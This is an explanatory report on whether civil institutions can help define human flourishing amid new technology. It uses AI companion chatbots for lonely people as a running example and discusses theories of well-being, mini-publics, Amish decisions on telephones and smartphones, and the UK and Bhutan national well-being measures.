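# Can civil institutions help determine what human flourishing means in the context of advanced technology?

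## The question and its terms

Human flourishing means a human life going well as a whole. Philosophers, religious traditions and ordinary people disagree about what "well" means, and the disagreement matters in practice when a new technology forces a choice, such as whether parents may edit an embryo's genes or how an AI system should talk to an unhappy person. People often reason about such choices together, in bodies such as congregations, citizens' juries and public consultations. It is unclear whether these bodies can help work out what a good life is, or can only settle what to do while people still disagree about it.

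For example, an eighty-year-old woman lives alone, sees few people and feels lonely. Her son offers to set up an AI companion for her, a chatbot built to hold friendly conversation and remember what she tells it. Would her life go better with it?

### What the trials can tell her son

Researchers have repeatedly tested such companions, with mixed results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one week-long experiment, they found reduced loneliness throughout.

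Longer trials have found less benefit from companion chatbots. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text an unfamiliar fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted a person reported lower loneliness, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 adults either talk to the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships.

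Heavy use looks worse, though the evidence is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. The trial randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but not the hours of use, so this link is only a correlation, and lonely people may chat more. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, and heavier users reported less time with others in person, which accounted for most of that link. The associations were small, and the second survey measured both time with others and well-being, so it cannot show which came first.

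None of these people is much like the eighty-year-old woman. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight randomised trials and found a small reduction in depressive symptoms and no significant effect on loneliness. But only three of the eight measured loneliness, and most used robots or cognitive training programs. Dunn herself thinks companions might help isolated elderly people more than they help students.

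Suppose a better trial settled all this for women in her position. It found that her evenings were more cheerful, she came to look forward to the conversations, her loneliness score dropped a little, and she called on her neighbour less often. Her son could know all of that and still not know whether her life was going better.

### Four accounts of a life going well

He lacks a view of which effects count, and for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry follows the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. It treats perfectionism, the idea that flourishing lies in the exercise of human capacities, as one explanation of why things belong on the list. This report treats perfectionism separately because it gives the son different evidence to look for.

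Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, and John Stuart Mill added quality, so that some pleasures outrank others whatever their amount. A hedonist would want a record of the woman's moods, kept for years, both during and outside the chats, since a pleasant hour that replaces a neighbour's visit may leave her worse off overall. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, kept something like this record for four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behaviour, and had 2,028 UK adults talk to one version every weekday. The more relationship-seeking versions lifted mood slightly more than the others, but the lift faded over the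 month, and these versions brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

For a hedonist, it does not matter in itself that nobody is on the other end of the conversation. Many people find this hard to accept, and Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is the usual illustration of why. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would not know you were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and be a certain way, as well as have the experience of it. The companion offers something similar on a small scale, though the woman at least knows what she is talking to. Hedonists can reply that the intuition against the machine is unreliable, and the encyclopedia warns against dismissing them because of that one example.

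On a desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that what she wants actually happens, whatever she feels. The companion satisfies a desire for pleasant conversation, but if she wants somebody to care about her, a convincing impression of care leaves that desire unmet. So the son should find out what she wants, and he then has to decide which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the drug then satisfies. On a theory that simply adds up satisfied desires, this is a gain. The UK trial had a faintly similar result, with Kirk and colleagues classing 23% of participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less. Desire theorists can answer Parfit by giving priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, or by counting only what a person would want if she were fully informed. The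 relevant question is then whether the woman would want to spend her evenings like this if she knew how the months would probably go.

Objective list theorists say that some things are good for a person for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied desire. Friendship is often on the list, and if it belongs there, it matters whether she has actually gained a friend. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue that she cannot have, because a friend cares about the other's good for its own sake, and it makes no sense to care about an AI agent in that way. Munn and Weijers (2025), in *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, defend a more flexible conception of friendship under which she can, and cite the experience of emotional support as one of its benefits. Measurements help only a little with this dispute. The students who texted with Sam got more expressions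 of empathy than those who texted with a person, but were less likely to respond in kind, and Li suspects that the chatbot fell short because it offered no chance to give something back. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted by Fortune (2026), says the sense of connection is missing because "there's nothing there". A defender of human–AI friendship can accept these findings and still deny that friendship requires what is missing.

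Critics often call objective lists elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some list theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which friendship benefits the woman only if she also enjoys or wants it.

Perfectionists would look at what she does. *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances* (2024), a philosophical paper on how technologies enable or restrict human capacities, lists these capacities as knowing, creating, being sociable, using the body and exercising the will. It warns that technology can degrade them in the long run. Zhang and colleagues recorded time spent with other people as a step towards well-being, but for a perfectionist it is closer to being part of well-being. A companion would do well by this standard if it nudged the woman to ring her sister, but badly if it took the place of the phone call, even if she were happier for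 it.

The four accounts agree about some results. If the companion left her sadder, more isolated and wishing she had never started, all four would give her son reason to switch it off, and he can learn from good trials whether that is likely. Where the accounts diverge, he has to choose between them or weigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that nobody has anything better to go on than reflective judgement, including hedonists and desire theorists as well as those who list goods. It adds that intuitions can be mistaken and that argument can help people see what they had missed. If so, it is worth asking whether people judge such things better together.

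### Civil institutions and how a mini-public works

The son may think the companion worthless and still hold that the choice is his mother's. A view about what is good for someone does not by itself justify imposing it. But a council deciding whether to buy companions for thousands of isolated residents, or a company deciding how warm its chatbot should be, has to choose for other people. Those people have different conceptions of the good, that is, different views of what makes a life worth living.

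In this report, a civil institution is a lasting body or organised process, outside the market and the central command of the state, in which people reason or decide together. Congregations qualify, as do citizens' juries commissioned by a government, because the jurors are not officials. A public process commissioned by a company can qualify on similar grounds, though it then matters a good deal who wrote the questions and who may ignore the answers. *Citizenship in a Networked Age* (Burbidge, 2020) describes the moral reasoning that such bodies are supposed to encourage, in which people consider the perspective of their wider community and the common good. The note sets out the argument of an Oxford research project and reports no measurements, so it is better read as expressing the hope that civil institutions encourage this reasoning than as evidence that they do.

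The most carefully designed of these institutions is the mini-public, a small group of citizens who learn about an issue, deliberate and report. If the council convenes one on AI companions, the organisers first set the question and invite people picked at random. From those who accept, they use a stratified lottery to draw a panel that resembles the population in age, sex, education and perhaps attitudes to technology. A citizens' assembly, the larger kind of mini-public, usually seats 100 to 150 people over several weekends; citizens' juries are smaller. The members read briefing material and question witnesses, who might include psychologists, care workers, campaigners and people who use companions. They then meet in small groups to exchange reasons that others could be expected to accept, while independent facilitators keep the discussion fair. Finally, the panel votes or looks for consensus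 and reports to the council, which is normally free to disregard the report.

Deliberation in this sense means exchanging reasons and information before judging. It distinguishes a mini-public from an opinion poll, which records the views people already hold. For AI companions the difference could be large. De Freitas and colleagues found that people underestimate how much a companion will ease their loneliness in the short run, and Kirk and colleagues found that people's first impressions of a relationship-seeking model overstate how engaging they will find it after a month. A panel that heard both findings would be better informed than the respondents to a telephone poll.

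The design still has weaknesses. The lottery can only choose among people willing to give up their weekends. Whoever picks the witnesses influences what the panel learns, and the conclusions it can reach depend on who frames the question. For example, a panel asked how the council should introduce companions may never consider whether the council should introduce them at all.

### Three things "help determine" can mean

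Suppose the panel concludes that company is worth little to a person who has nobody to care for in return, and recommends that the council pay for volunteer visitors before it pays for chatbots. The panel might have achieved three different things.

The panel might have discovered that the claim about company was true, perhaps because a widower told its members what it was like to stop being needed. In that case, the claim was true before the panel met, and a second panel that reached the opposite conclusion would be mistaken.

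The agreement might instead have made the claim true. On this reading, the claim was neither true nor false until people agreed, and an opposite agreement would have made the opposite true. This is hard to believe about severe pain, but easier to believe about a shared day of rest, whose value to each person depends partly on everyone keeping it.

Or the panel might only have settled what to do. The council gets a policy that most residents can accept, and nobody has to change their mind about friendship or loneliness. If the panel had decided differently, the council would have a different policy, but neither decision would necessarily be wrong about the good.

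These achievements call for different evidence. A fair procedure and general acceptance are strong evidence that a panel settled a matter well, but much weaker evidence that it discovered anything. An institution may also achieve more than one of them at once, so all three need checking in each of the seven cases that follow, from Amish congregations to the AI companies that asked the public how their models should behave.

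### Terms from philosophy and from AI

Which of the three is possible depends partly on what moral claims are. Philosophers usually state the main positions for morality in general, but the same positions can be taken on claims about what is good for a person.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or agrees to. If some claims about well-being are also true in this way, a panel can be right or wrong about companionship, much as a trial jury can be right or wrong about who broke a window.

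Constructivists hold that moral claims are true because a suitable procedure or standpoint would endorse them. They disagree about which procedure or standpoint is suitable, but few would say that any real deliberative assembly fully meets the standard.

According to expressivism, moral claims express attitudes or commitments instead of describing facts. On this view, someone who says the chatbot has made the woman's life worse is taking a stand about how to live.

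Value pluralism is the claim that there are several real goods and that they cannot all be reduced to one scale. This is different from the fact that people disagree. The woman might recognise both comfort and mutual care as good but find no common measure for them. Even a well-informed panel may then have no single best answer to give her.

In AI development, alignment means making a system act according to intended goals or values, but the definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. Developers commonly train models on the preferences people express after a single conversation, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models have grown more social. Across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, they found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

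A model specification is a written statement of how an AI model should behave. Anthropic's is called a constitution, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Such a document could tell a model to encourage a lonely user to see other people, or to offer whatever company the user asks for. To choose between them, its writers would need some view of what is good for the user.

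## Amish congregations deciding which technologies to accept

The Amish are a Christian group descended from the Anabaptists of the Reformation and best known for travelling by horse and buggy. Each congregation decides which technologies its members may own and use, often after some of them have been using a device for years. Congregations have made such decisions since the telephone reached Amish farms more than a century ago.

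According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), about 421,200 Amish people live in North America, in 3,285 congregations, or church districts, of roughly 20 to 40 households each. No central body issues rulings to the districts, but each pays attention to what neighbouring districts do because it wants to remain in fellowship with them.

### How a district decides

Each district has an Ordnung (German for "order"), a set of rules that members almost never write down. It covers dress, buggies, schooling and divorce as well as technology. People join the church by baptism as young adults. Their baptismal vow is a lifelong commitment to obey the church and keep its rules, as Umble explains in *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003), a study of the telephone in Amish country. A bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all men chosen by lot, lead the district.

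Members review the Ordnung twice a year, at a council meeting two weeks before communion. Miller, in *What Happens At An Amish Communion Service?*, describes the procedure in her settlement in Holmes County, Ohio. The leaders first meet to discuss any changes they might bring to the members and to make sure they agree. At the council meeting, which only baptised members attend, the bishop goes through the rules and says that the leaders are united on them. The ministers then ask each person for their "Rot", or counsel, and everyone may voice concerns. If everyone agrees, the church holds communion. If not, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, the congregation has to deal with the outstanding issues first.

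Assent involves more than a vote. A reader commenting on Miller's account wrote that his Amish son says into a minister's ear that he is in unity with the Ordnung, wishes to hold communion with everyone present, and wants to be corrected if he has offended anyone. A member who refuses to say this can in principle hold up communion, the most solemn event of the church year, which gives each member some power but also a strong reason not to use it.

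Much of the deciding happens outside the meeting. In *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), the historian Steven Nolt describes informal discussion, attention to what neighbouring districts do, and a good deal of everyday practicality. The burden of proof is on those who want change, but the formal review mostly reaffirms old customs, which leaves room to experiment with anything tradition does not cover. Members may push a boundary for months or years before the church either accepts the new practice or asks them to pull back. Leaders sometimes allow a device temporarily, or wait to see how it affects another district.

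The Star's *What we can learn from the Amish about life* (2025), which draws on an interview with Nolt, describes a simpler process of a practical trial, a vote and a bishop's veto. According to Nolt's own article, the bishop cannot decide for the church, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a change or ignore one that members are gradually adopting.

### What members ask about a device

Amish churches ban few technologies outright. Nolt writes that they mainly worry that a device will make people self-reliant, so that they stop needing one another. They object to cars because members of a family that owns one travel separately and end up living separate lives. They are wary of mains electricity because having a socket in every room makes it easy for a household to add appliances without discussing them first.

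The same worry explains why the Amish may use some technologies that they may not own, which can look like hypocrisy. An Amish man may pay a non-Amish driver to take him somewhere but may not own a car, because someone who has to ask for a lift still depends on other people. Similarly, a shopkeeper may lease a building with electric lights but not install them at home.

The rules also depend on location. They are strictest in schools, then in homes, because children grow up and the congregation worships there. They are looser in the barn, and looser still on a distant building site. Members also consider pride. Amish America explains the restrictions on clothing and buggy styles as a way to prevent pride and envy, and treats submission to the rules as practice in humility.

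Of the four accounts of well-being, these tests fit best with an objective list that includes humility, mutual dependence and time spent with others. They don't depend on how much pleasure a device gives its owner or how badly he wants it. An Amish member would add that these goods belong on the list because they are part of following Christ.

### The telephone

Bell opened a telephone service in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in 1879, and rural lines spread after its key patents expired in 1893. Umble describes farmers stringing wire between fence posts to connect four to six neighbours on one party line. Newspapers and advertisers promised that telephones would bring market prices, help in emergencies and relief from loneliness on farms. An anti-telephone tract that circulated in the area described the telephone as handy but called it "a sinful network". Some Amish families installed telephones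 anyway, and their church seems to have allowed it for several years.

A quarrel then broke out when two women talked about a third over a party line while she listened in on her own receiver, according to one of the few written Amish accounts, quoted in Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*. The dispute reached the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Leaders also objected that the telephone was unnecessary, brought members into association with outsiders and encouraged individualism. Nolt adds that a call leaves out the dress, body language and silences that give in-person conversation its context.

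In 1910 the Lancaster Amish disconnected their home telephones, but some members refused, and the church lost about a fifth of its members in a split. Old Order Amish today remember the telephone as a main cause. The Beachy Amish, who came out of the group that left, say the quarrel was more about shunning, the practice of avoiding people the church has expelled. These differing accounts make it hard to tell how many people left over the telephone itself.

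The Old Order Mennonites of the same county, who shared the Amish dialect, plain dress and Anabaptist origins, decided differently. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones, and in 1905 he told members not to hold telephone-company stock. Two years later his most conservative deacon begged him not to split the church, and Martin then allowed lay people, but not clergy, to have telephones. Mennonite leaders in Ontario restricted telephones to businesses, and the Ohio and Indiana groups divided over them. Umble notes that Old Order Mennonites and Old Order Amish both thrive in Lancaster County today. So the telephone did not have to ruin such a community, although the Amish may still have been right about its effect on theirs.

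Amish families eventually put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes, where several households could make necessary calls but not chat from their kitchens. The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* (2006) describes at least twelve such booths that Amish and Old Order Mennonite families had hidden around St. Mary's County, Maryland, including one in an old oil tank and another in a former chicken coop. Elsewhere, businesspeople gradually moved their telephones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a half-hour early in the morning as the best time to call, when the owner stands by the telephone.

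### Computers and smartphones

Old Order Amish churches forbid members to own personal computers, but many Amish businesses need invoices and spreadsheets. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, built a "plain computer" that could produce both and had no modem, sound or games. Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, found several similar arrangements during three years of fieldwork. In one settlement, about a hundred construction crews left each day and needed to make calls from the road, but ministers feared that mobile phones would lead to private affairs by text message and to pornography. As a compromise, each crew shares a "black-box phone", a landline handset that connects to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry and cannot send texts or reach the internet.

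Mobile phones at first seemed like a small extension of the old rules. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites that didn't yet have landlines, and supporters argued that they were shared business tools kept away from the home. Nolt thinks the phones would probably have won wider acceptance if they had not gained cameras, texting and, after 2007, fast internet access.

In 2014, Amish parents in Lancaster County asked a businessman who had given up his mobile phone to speak to their teenagers about its hazards. He listed pornography and compulsive use, but his main objection was that people can't consistently make good choices alone, and a private screen hides their choices from those who might help. On this view, the smartphone is worse than the car because it weakens the congregation's ability to judge any technology.

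Districts again differed on which phones to accept. Nolt visited some in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had given up mobile phones in exchange for being allowed cordless phones that ran on a wireless box. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, mobile phones had been fairly common for at least a decade. The Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York, among the most conservative groups, would not speak into any telephone and asked neighbours to make calls for them.

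Rules against smartphones are also hard to enforce. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones despite their church's ban, and one minister she knew well had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She interprets this as freedom to adapt a tool to one's work while respecting shared values. In "Tech-savvy Amish", a review of her book in Anabaptist World, David Weaver-Zercher compares it to a son who respects his father's values by breaking the rules only when his father isn't looking. Ems interviewed about thirty Amish "thought leaders", and many of her contacts ran businesses, so she may have heard more from people for whom the compromises work. One Lancaster County mother told the news agency dpa, in an article republished by The Star, that she had confiscated her teenagers' first phone and they had bought another.

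There is much less evidence about AI. Ems recommends that non-Amish people decide collectively how to use it, as the Amish have done with phones, but reports no Amish decision about AI.

### Leaders, women, schooling and the cost of leaving

These decisions are only as good as members' freedom to disagree, and critics doubt that members have much. The leaders agree on a position before anyone else speaks. Another commenter on Miller's account reported secondhand that someone had attended Old Order council meetings for fifteen years and heard only agreement. Peaceful Societies (2007) reports that the Amish men who talked to a local newspaper about phones all asked for anonymity. But bishops cannot simply impose rules, and members have ways to pressure them. In some churches, mobile phones became accepted by default because most members already had one.

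Women cannot be ordained, but each baptised woman has the same vote as a man, and Nolt mentions anecdotal evidence that women's opinions have sometimes been decisive. The vote only partly answers the objection. The 1910 leaders complained specifically of women's gossip, when telephone companies were advertising telephones to farm women as a way to visit friends. Telephones later came back in large part because of business. The ban may have burdened women at home more, though nobody seems to have measured this.

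Amish children usually leave school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. In Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled on grounds of religious freedom that Wisconsin could not make them stay until sixteen. State courts had fined three fathers five dollars each for keeping their children out of high school. The fathers argued that high school would teach worldly values and take teenagers away from the community just when they should be learning its work and faith. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, reasoned that one or two more years of school would add little for children preparing for Amish life. He also saw no evidence that those who later left the community would become a burden on society, given the practical skills and work habits they had learned. A merely philosophical preference for simple living, such as Henry David Thoreau's, would not have qualified for the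 exemption.

Justice Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's without asking what the children wanted. A child might hope to be a pianist or an astronaut, and the parents' decision could permanently close off that life. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she objected to high school on religious grounds, so Douglas accepted the ruling only for her father. He wanted the children in the other two cases heard first. Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, and that nobody had shown any conflict between them and their children.

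Douglas's point also applies to baptism. Elizabethtown College estimates that 85% or more of Amish children join the church as young adults, after teenage years in which many try phones and other things the church forbids. This high rate may not reflect free consent, because someone who declines baptism has eight years of schooling and cannot marry a church member. Someone who leaves after baptism faces excommunication and shunning, which Ems says can be devastating. Defenders answer that these practices are meant to save the person's soul, and that someone who confesses can usually return after about six weeks. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that people who leave tend to stay close to Amish populations.

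The retention figures suggest that people stay partly because leaving is hard. A summary of research reposted as MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* puts losses at under 6% in more traditional families and about half in the most progressive. If people stayed only because they approved of the rules, the strictest rules would be the most popular. Donald Kraybill, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to how distant and intimidating the outside world seems to children of conservative families, whereas children of progressive families have less to adjust to. Few outsiders join, either. Amish America's *Study* reports that Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff could identify only 154 converts in nearly a century. High retention is therefore weak evidence that members' lives go better under the rules. Philosophers debate the broader question of when a right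 to leave makes a group's authority legitimate.

### Judging from a shared faith

Even so, the Lancaster Amish learned from living with party lines what kind of trouble the telephone caused, which they could hardly have worked out in advance. With the shared booth, they kept emergency calls while removing most of the opportunity for gossip. John Dewey thought people should test values in practice in much this way. Some of the benefit also depended on agreement among the Amish, because an evening without calls is worth more when the neighbours have no telephone either and may walk over to visit.

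The Amish tested the telephone against a standard they had promised to uphold at baptism, a humble life lived close to the church and apart from the world. When some Lancaster members challenged that standard itself, their leaders offered no trial period. Christianity Today's *Growth of evangelicals has some Amish leaders worried* (2007) describes dozens of families drawn to a more individual kind of faith, and leaders who responded by banning large prayer meetings and Bible readings. Bishops traditionally expel strident members before communion, and one Amish man thought as many as twelve more excommunications might follow. Unity at the council meeting therefore depends partly on who has already left or been expelled. A government that asks its citizens what makes life go well cannot assume they share a faith or expel those who disagree.

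## Governments asking the public what well-being consists of

A government that wants to track how well its citizens' lives are going has to decide what to measure. The usual measure of national progress is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces, which omits much of what people care about. To replace or supplement GDP, someone has to list the things that make a life go well, and a government, unlike a church, can't take that list from its members' baptismal vows. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who both developed the capability approach, disagree about who should write the list.

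### Nussbaum's list and Sen's objection

Capability theorists judge how a person is doing by what she is really able to do and be, rather than by her income or how satisfied she feels. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. The approach resembles an objective list theory whose items are opportunities. Capability theorists would care whether the eighty-year-old woman with the AI companion had a real chance of human company, even if she preferred the chatbot.

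Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: a life of normal length; bodily health; bodily integrity, including safety from assault; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason, meaning the ability to form and reflect on a conception of the good; affiliation with others; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. She holds that a just state brings every citizen up to a threshold in each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

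Her best argument for fixing a list in advance is that people adapt to deprivation. A woman who has been hungry or beaten all her life may regard this as normal and not mention it when an official asks what she needs. Sen had himself pointed out this problem. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, almost half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Yet widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Nussbaum adds that "freedom" by itself gives a government no guidance because some freedoms are trivial and others, such as the freedom of rich people to buy political influence, harm other people.

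Sen has used short lists himself, but he objects to a single list that theorists fix before any public discussion. What belongs on a list depends on its purpose and on circumstances, which technology can change. He argued that when India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country, but that this ability became important once the internet existed. Sen also thinks discussion is the best remedy for adaptation, because the widows might have judged their health differently after comparing it with other people's.

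Nussbaum's position is closer to Sen's than this makes it sound, because she presents her list as open to revision and leaves each country to work out the details. They differ when a public fairly discusses what well-being consists of and still leaves out something like women's safety from assault. Nussbaum can say that the public is wrong, while Sen, who has no list with which to overrule it, can say that it should keep talking.

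### The UK's national debate

In November 2010, the prime minister, David Cameron, asked the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to measure national well-being. A year earlier, Sen had helped lead a commission for the French president that recommended a similar shift from measuring production to measuring well-being. The ONS asked the public "What matters to you?" in a national debate that ran until 15 April 2011.

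According to the ONS's *Measuring what matters* (2011), the debate drew about 34,000 contributions, including more than 7,900 completed questionnaires. The ONS also held 175 events for some 7,250 people, among them schoolchildren, hospital patients, carers, religious groups and residents of sheltered housing. A later ONS text, quoted by the researcher Susan Oman in *'Free-text' and 'forced-choices'*, puts attendance at 2,750. People chose whether to take part, and the ONS acknowledged that the findings were not necessarily representative of the population.

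The questionnaire offered a list of things that might matter, and the most common choices were health, good connections with friends and family, a good relationship with a partner, job satisfaction and economic security, and the state of the environment. People who wrote postcards or spoke at events gave more varied answers. Children mentioned eating breakfast and playing computer games, some young adults listed make-up, alcohol and fast food, and some older people regretted the loss of a sense of community. Many more people than the statisticians expected wrote about religion, particularly Christianity. The statisticians were also surprised that most comments about the environment concerned good local green spaces rather than wider problems.

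People mostly ticked boxes or stated what they already valued rather than deliberating. There was some discussion online and at the events, but few participants had to answer someone who disagreed. The debate was therefore a weak test of public reasoning as Sen understands it, and it gave little protection against the adaptation that worries Nussbaum.

ONS staff then used the responses and existing research to draw up a framework of domains such as health and education. To fill the domains, they pooled the measures people had suggested with indicators that governments and international bodies already used. They planned to keep measures that were statistically robust, comparable between countries, available for past years and likely to remain available, possible to break down by group and area, and acceptable to experts. A second round of selection would consider whether the measures covered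 the domains without overlap, responded to policy and made sense to the public. These requirements are sensible for a statistic, but they also favour things that governments have counted for years.

Just under a third of respondents to a second version of the questionnaire said that religion or spirituality mattered to them and should be included, according to a comment by Clive Field on British Religion in Numbers' *National Well-Being*. The ONS responded in 2012 that it had found no appropriate measure of religion, faith, spirituality or values. In *Whose well-being*, Jenkins (2014) thinks faith could have been included, though he doesn't argue that it should have been. He grants that counting worshippers would be crude, but notes that the programme counted people in work without asking whether their jobs were worthwhile.

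Supporters of the arts did a little better. Oman complained that the debate had shown how much the public valued cultural participation, yet the proposed domains did not mention it. ArtsProfessional reported in 2012 that the ONS still declined to measure participation in the arts after a campaign and a second consultation. The ONS added a question about satisfaction with leisure time, on the grounds that this avoided judging particular activities to be good for people. But it kept a measure of how many people volunteered, which is hard to justify without such a judgement. By 2014 Jenkins was describing access to culture as something the programme counted, so the campaigners seem to have partly succeeded.

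The ONS's list of national well-being measures grew from 44 to 60 in 2023, and the ONS has now added seven headline measures that it can update every quarter (Heys, 2026, *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being*). They are life satisfaction, trust in others, self-reported health, young people outside education and work, GDP per head, trust in government and greenhouse gas emissions per head. The choice draws on domains that a United Nations expert group recommended. Friends and family, among the most popular answers in 2011, are not in the headline set, which uses trust in others to represent social life. The set also omits local green space. When the quarterly emissions statistics were paused, the ONS used the share of energy from low-carbon sources instead (ONS, 2026, *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*).

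Heys describes the seven as early signals that complement the full set, which the ONS still publishes once a year. There is also a case for preferring emissions to parks, since people who are not yet born could not send in their views. But that argument is about whose good counts, and the public could have heard it and replied.

### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness

Fewer than a fifth of participants in the UK's online survey wanted a single number for national well-being. Bhutan publishes such a number, the Gross National Happiness (GNH) index. The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies, a government research body, built the index using a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster had devised for measuring poverty.

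The index covers nine domains. Five concern people's own lives: health, education, living standards, psychological well-being and time use. The other four, culture, community, government and the natural environment, concern what people share. Each domain has two to four indicators, 33 in all. *Gross National Happiness*, from OPHI, the Oxford research centre where Alkire works, explains that the domains carry equal weight because the designers consider them equally important in themselves. Within a domain, objective indicators count for much more than people's own reports.

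The Centre sets a sufficiency threshold for every indicator, the level at which a person has enough of it. Its researchers used international or national standards where they could find them and their own judgement elsewhere, and they consulted officials and rural focus groups. They add up the weights of the indicators in which a person has enough. If the total reaches 66%, they count her as happy, regardless of how she would describe herself, and leave any remaining shortfalls out of the index. If it doesn't, they classify her as "not yet happy" and record how far she is from having enough in all the indicators.

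The index is then one minus the share of people not yet happy multiplied by their average shortfall. In 2022, when the Centre surveyed over 11,000 people, 51.92% were not yet happy. On average they had enough in 57.89% of the weighted indicators, a shortfall of 42.11%. So

GNH = 1 − (0.5192 × 0.4211) = 0.781.

That was up from 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015, as OPHI (2023) reports.

The 66% cutoff is a judgement about how much of a good life a person needs to count as happy, and it greatly affects the result. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators as Possible CC Adaptation Indicators* gives the size and average sufficiency of four groups of people, which is enough to recalculate the index with a cutoff of 50% or 77%.

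| Sufficiency needed to count as happy | People counted as happy, 2022 | Index, 2010 | Index, 2015 | Index, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.6% | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.965 |
| 66% (official) | 48.1% | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.781 |
| 77% | 9.5% | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.669 |

From the same survey answers, the designers of Bhutan's index could count nearly everyone as happy or hardly anyone, depending on where they drew the line. The index rises over time wherever the line is drawn, so the claim that things improved doesn't depend on this choice, but it could depend on others, such as the weights. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) attributes the rise mainly to housing, income, schooling, services, literacy and positive emotions, while mental health, healthy days and cultural and political participation got worse. If the designers had given health and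 culture more weight and living standards less, they would have found a smaller improvement, and perhaps none.

The 66% line also rests on a philosophical assumption, that doing well in some domains can make up for doing badly in others. Six of the nine equally weighted domains make up 66.7%, so a woman can fall short in all of health, education and living standards and still count as happy. Nussbaum would reject this because she thinks culture and community can't compensate for untreated illness. A defender of the index might reply that people differ in what they need, and that a nun with few possessions and little formal schooling may be living very well.

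The indicator for Driglam Namzha, Bhutan's traditional code of dress and conduct, also declined. The code's history is a reason for caution in counting this as a loss, though some Bhutanese will regard it as one. The government imposed the code nationwide in 1989, including on the Nepali-speaking minority in the south, and tens of thousands of that minority fled or were expelled over the next few years. People who had left could not take part in later surveys or focus groups. Cases like this make Nussbaum's fixed list attractive, since a majority may sincerely agree on a cultural good that harms a minority badly.

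### What a survey of 22 countries can tell

Perhaps researchers could avoid such arguments by collecting more data. In the largest attempt to survey flourishing, *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, using samples designed to be nationally representative. They plan to question the same people every year for five years. Their main index averages the answers to twelve questions, each scored from 0 to 10, two for each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

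Indonesia had the highest average, at 8.10, and Japan the lowest, at 5.89. The UK had the third lowest, at 6.79. People in different countries may use a ten-point scale differently, so comparisons within a country are more reliable than this ranking.

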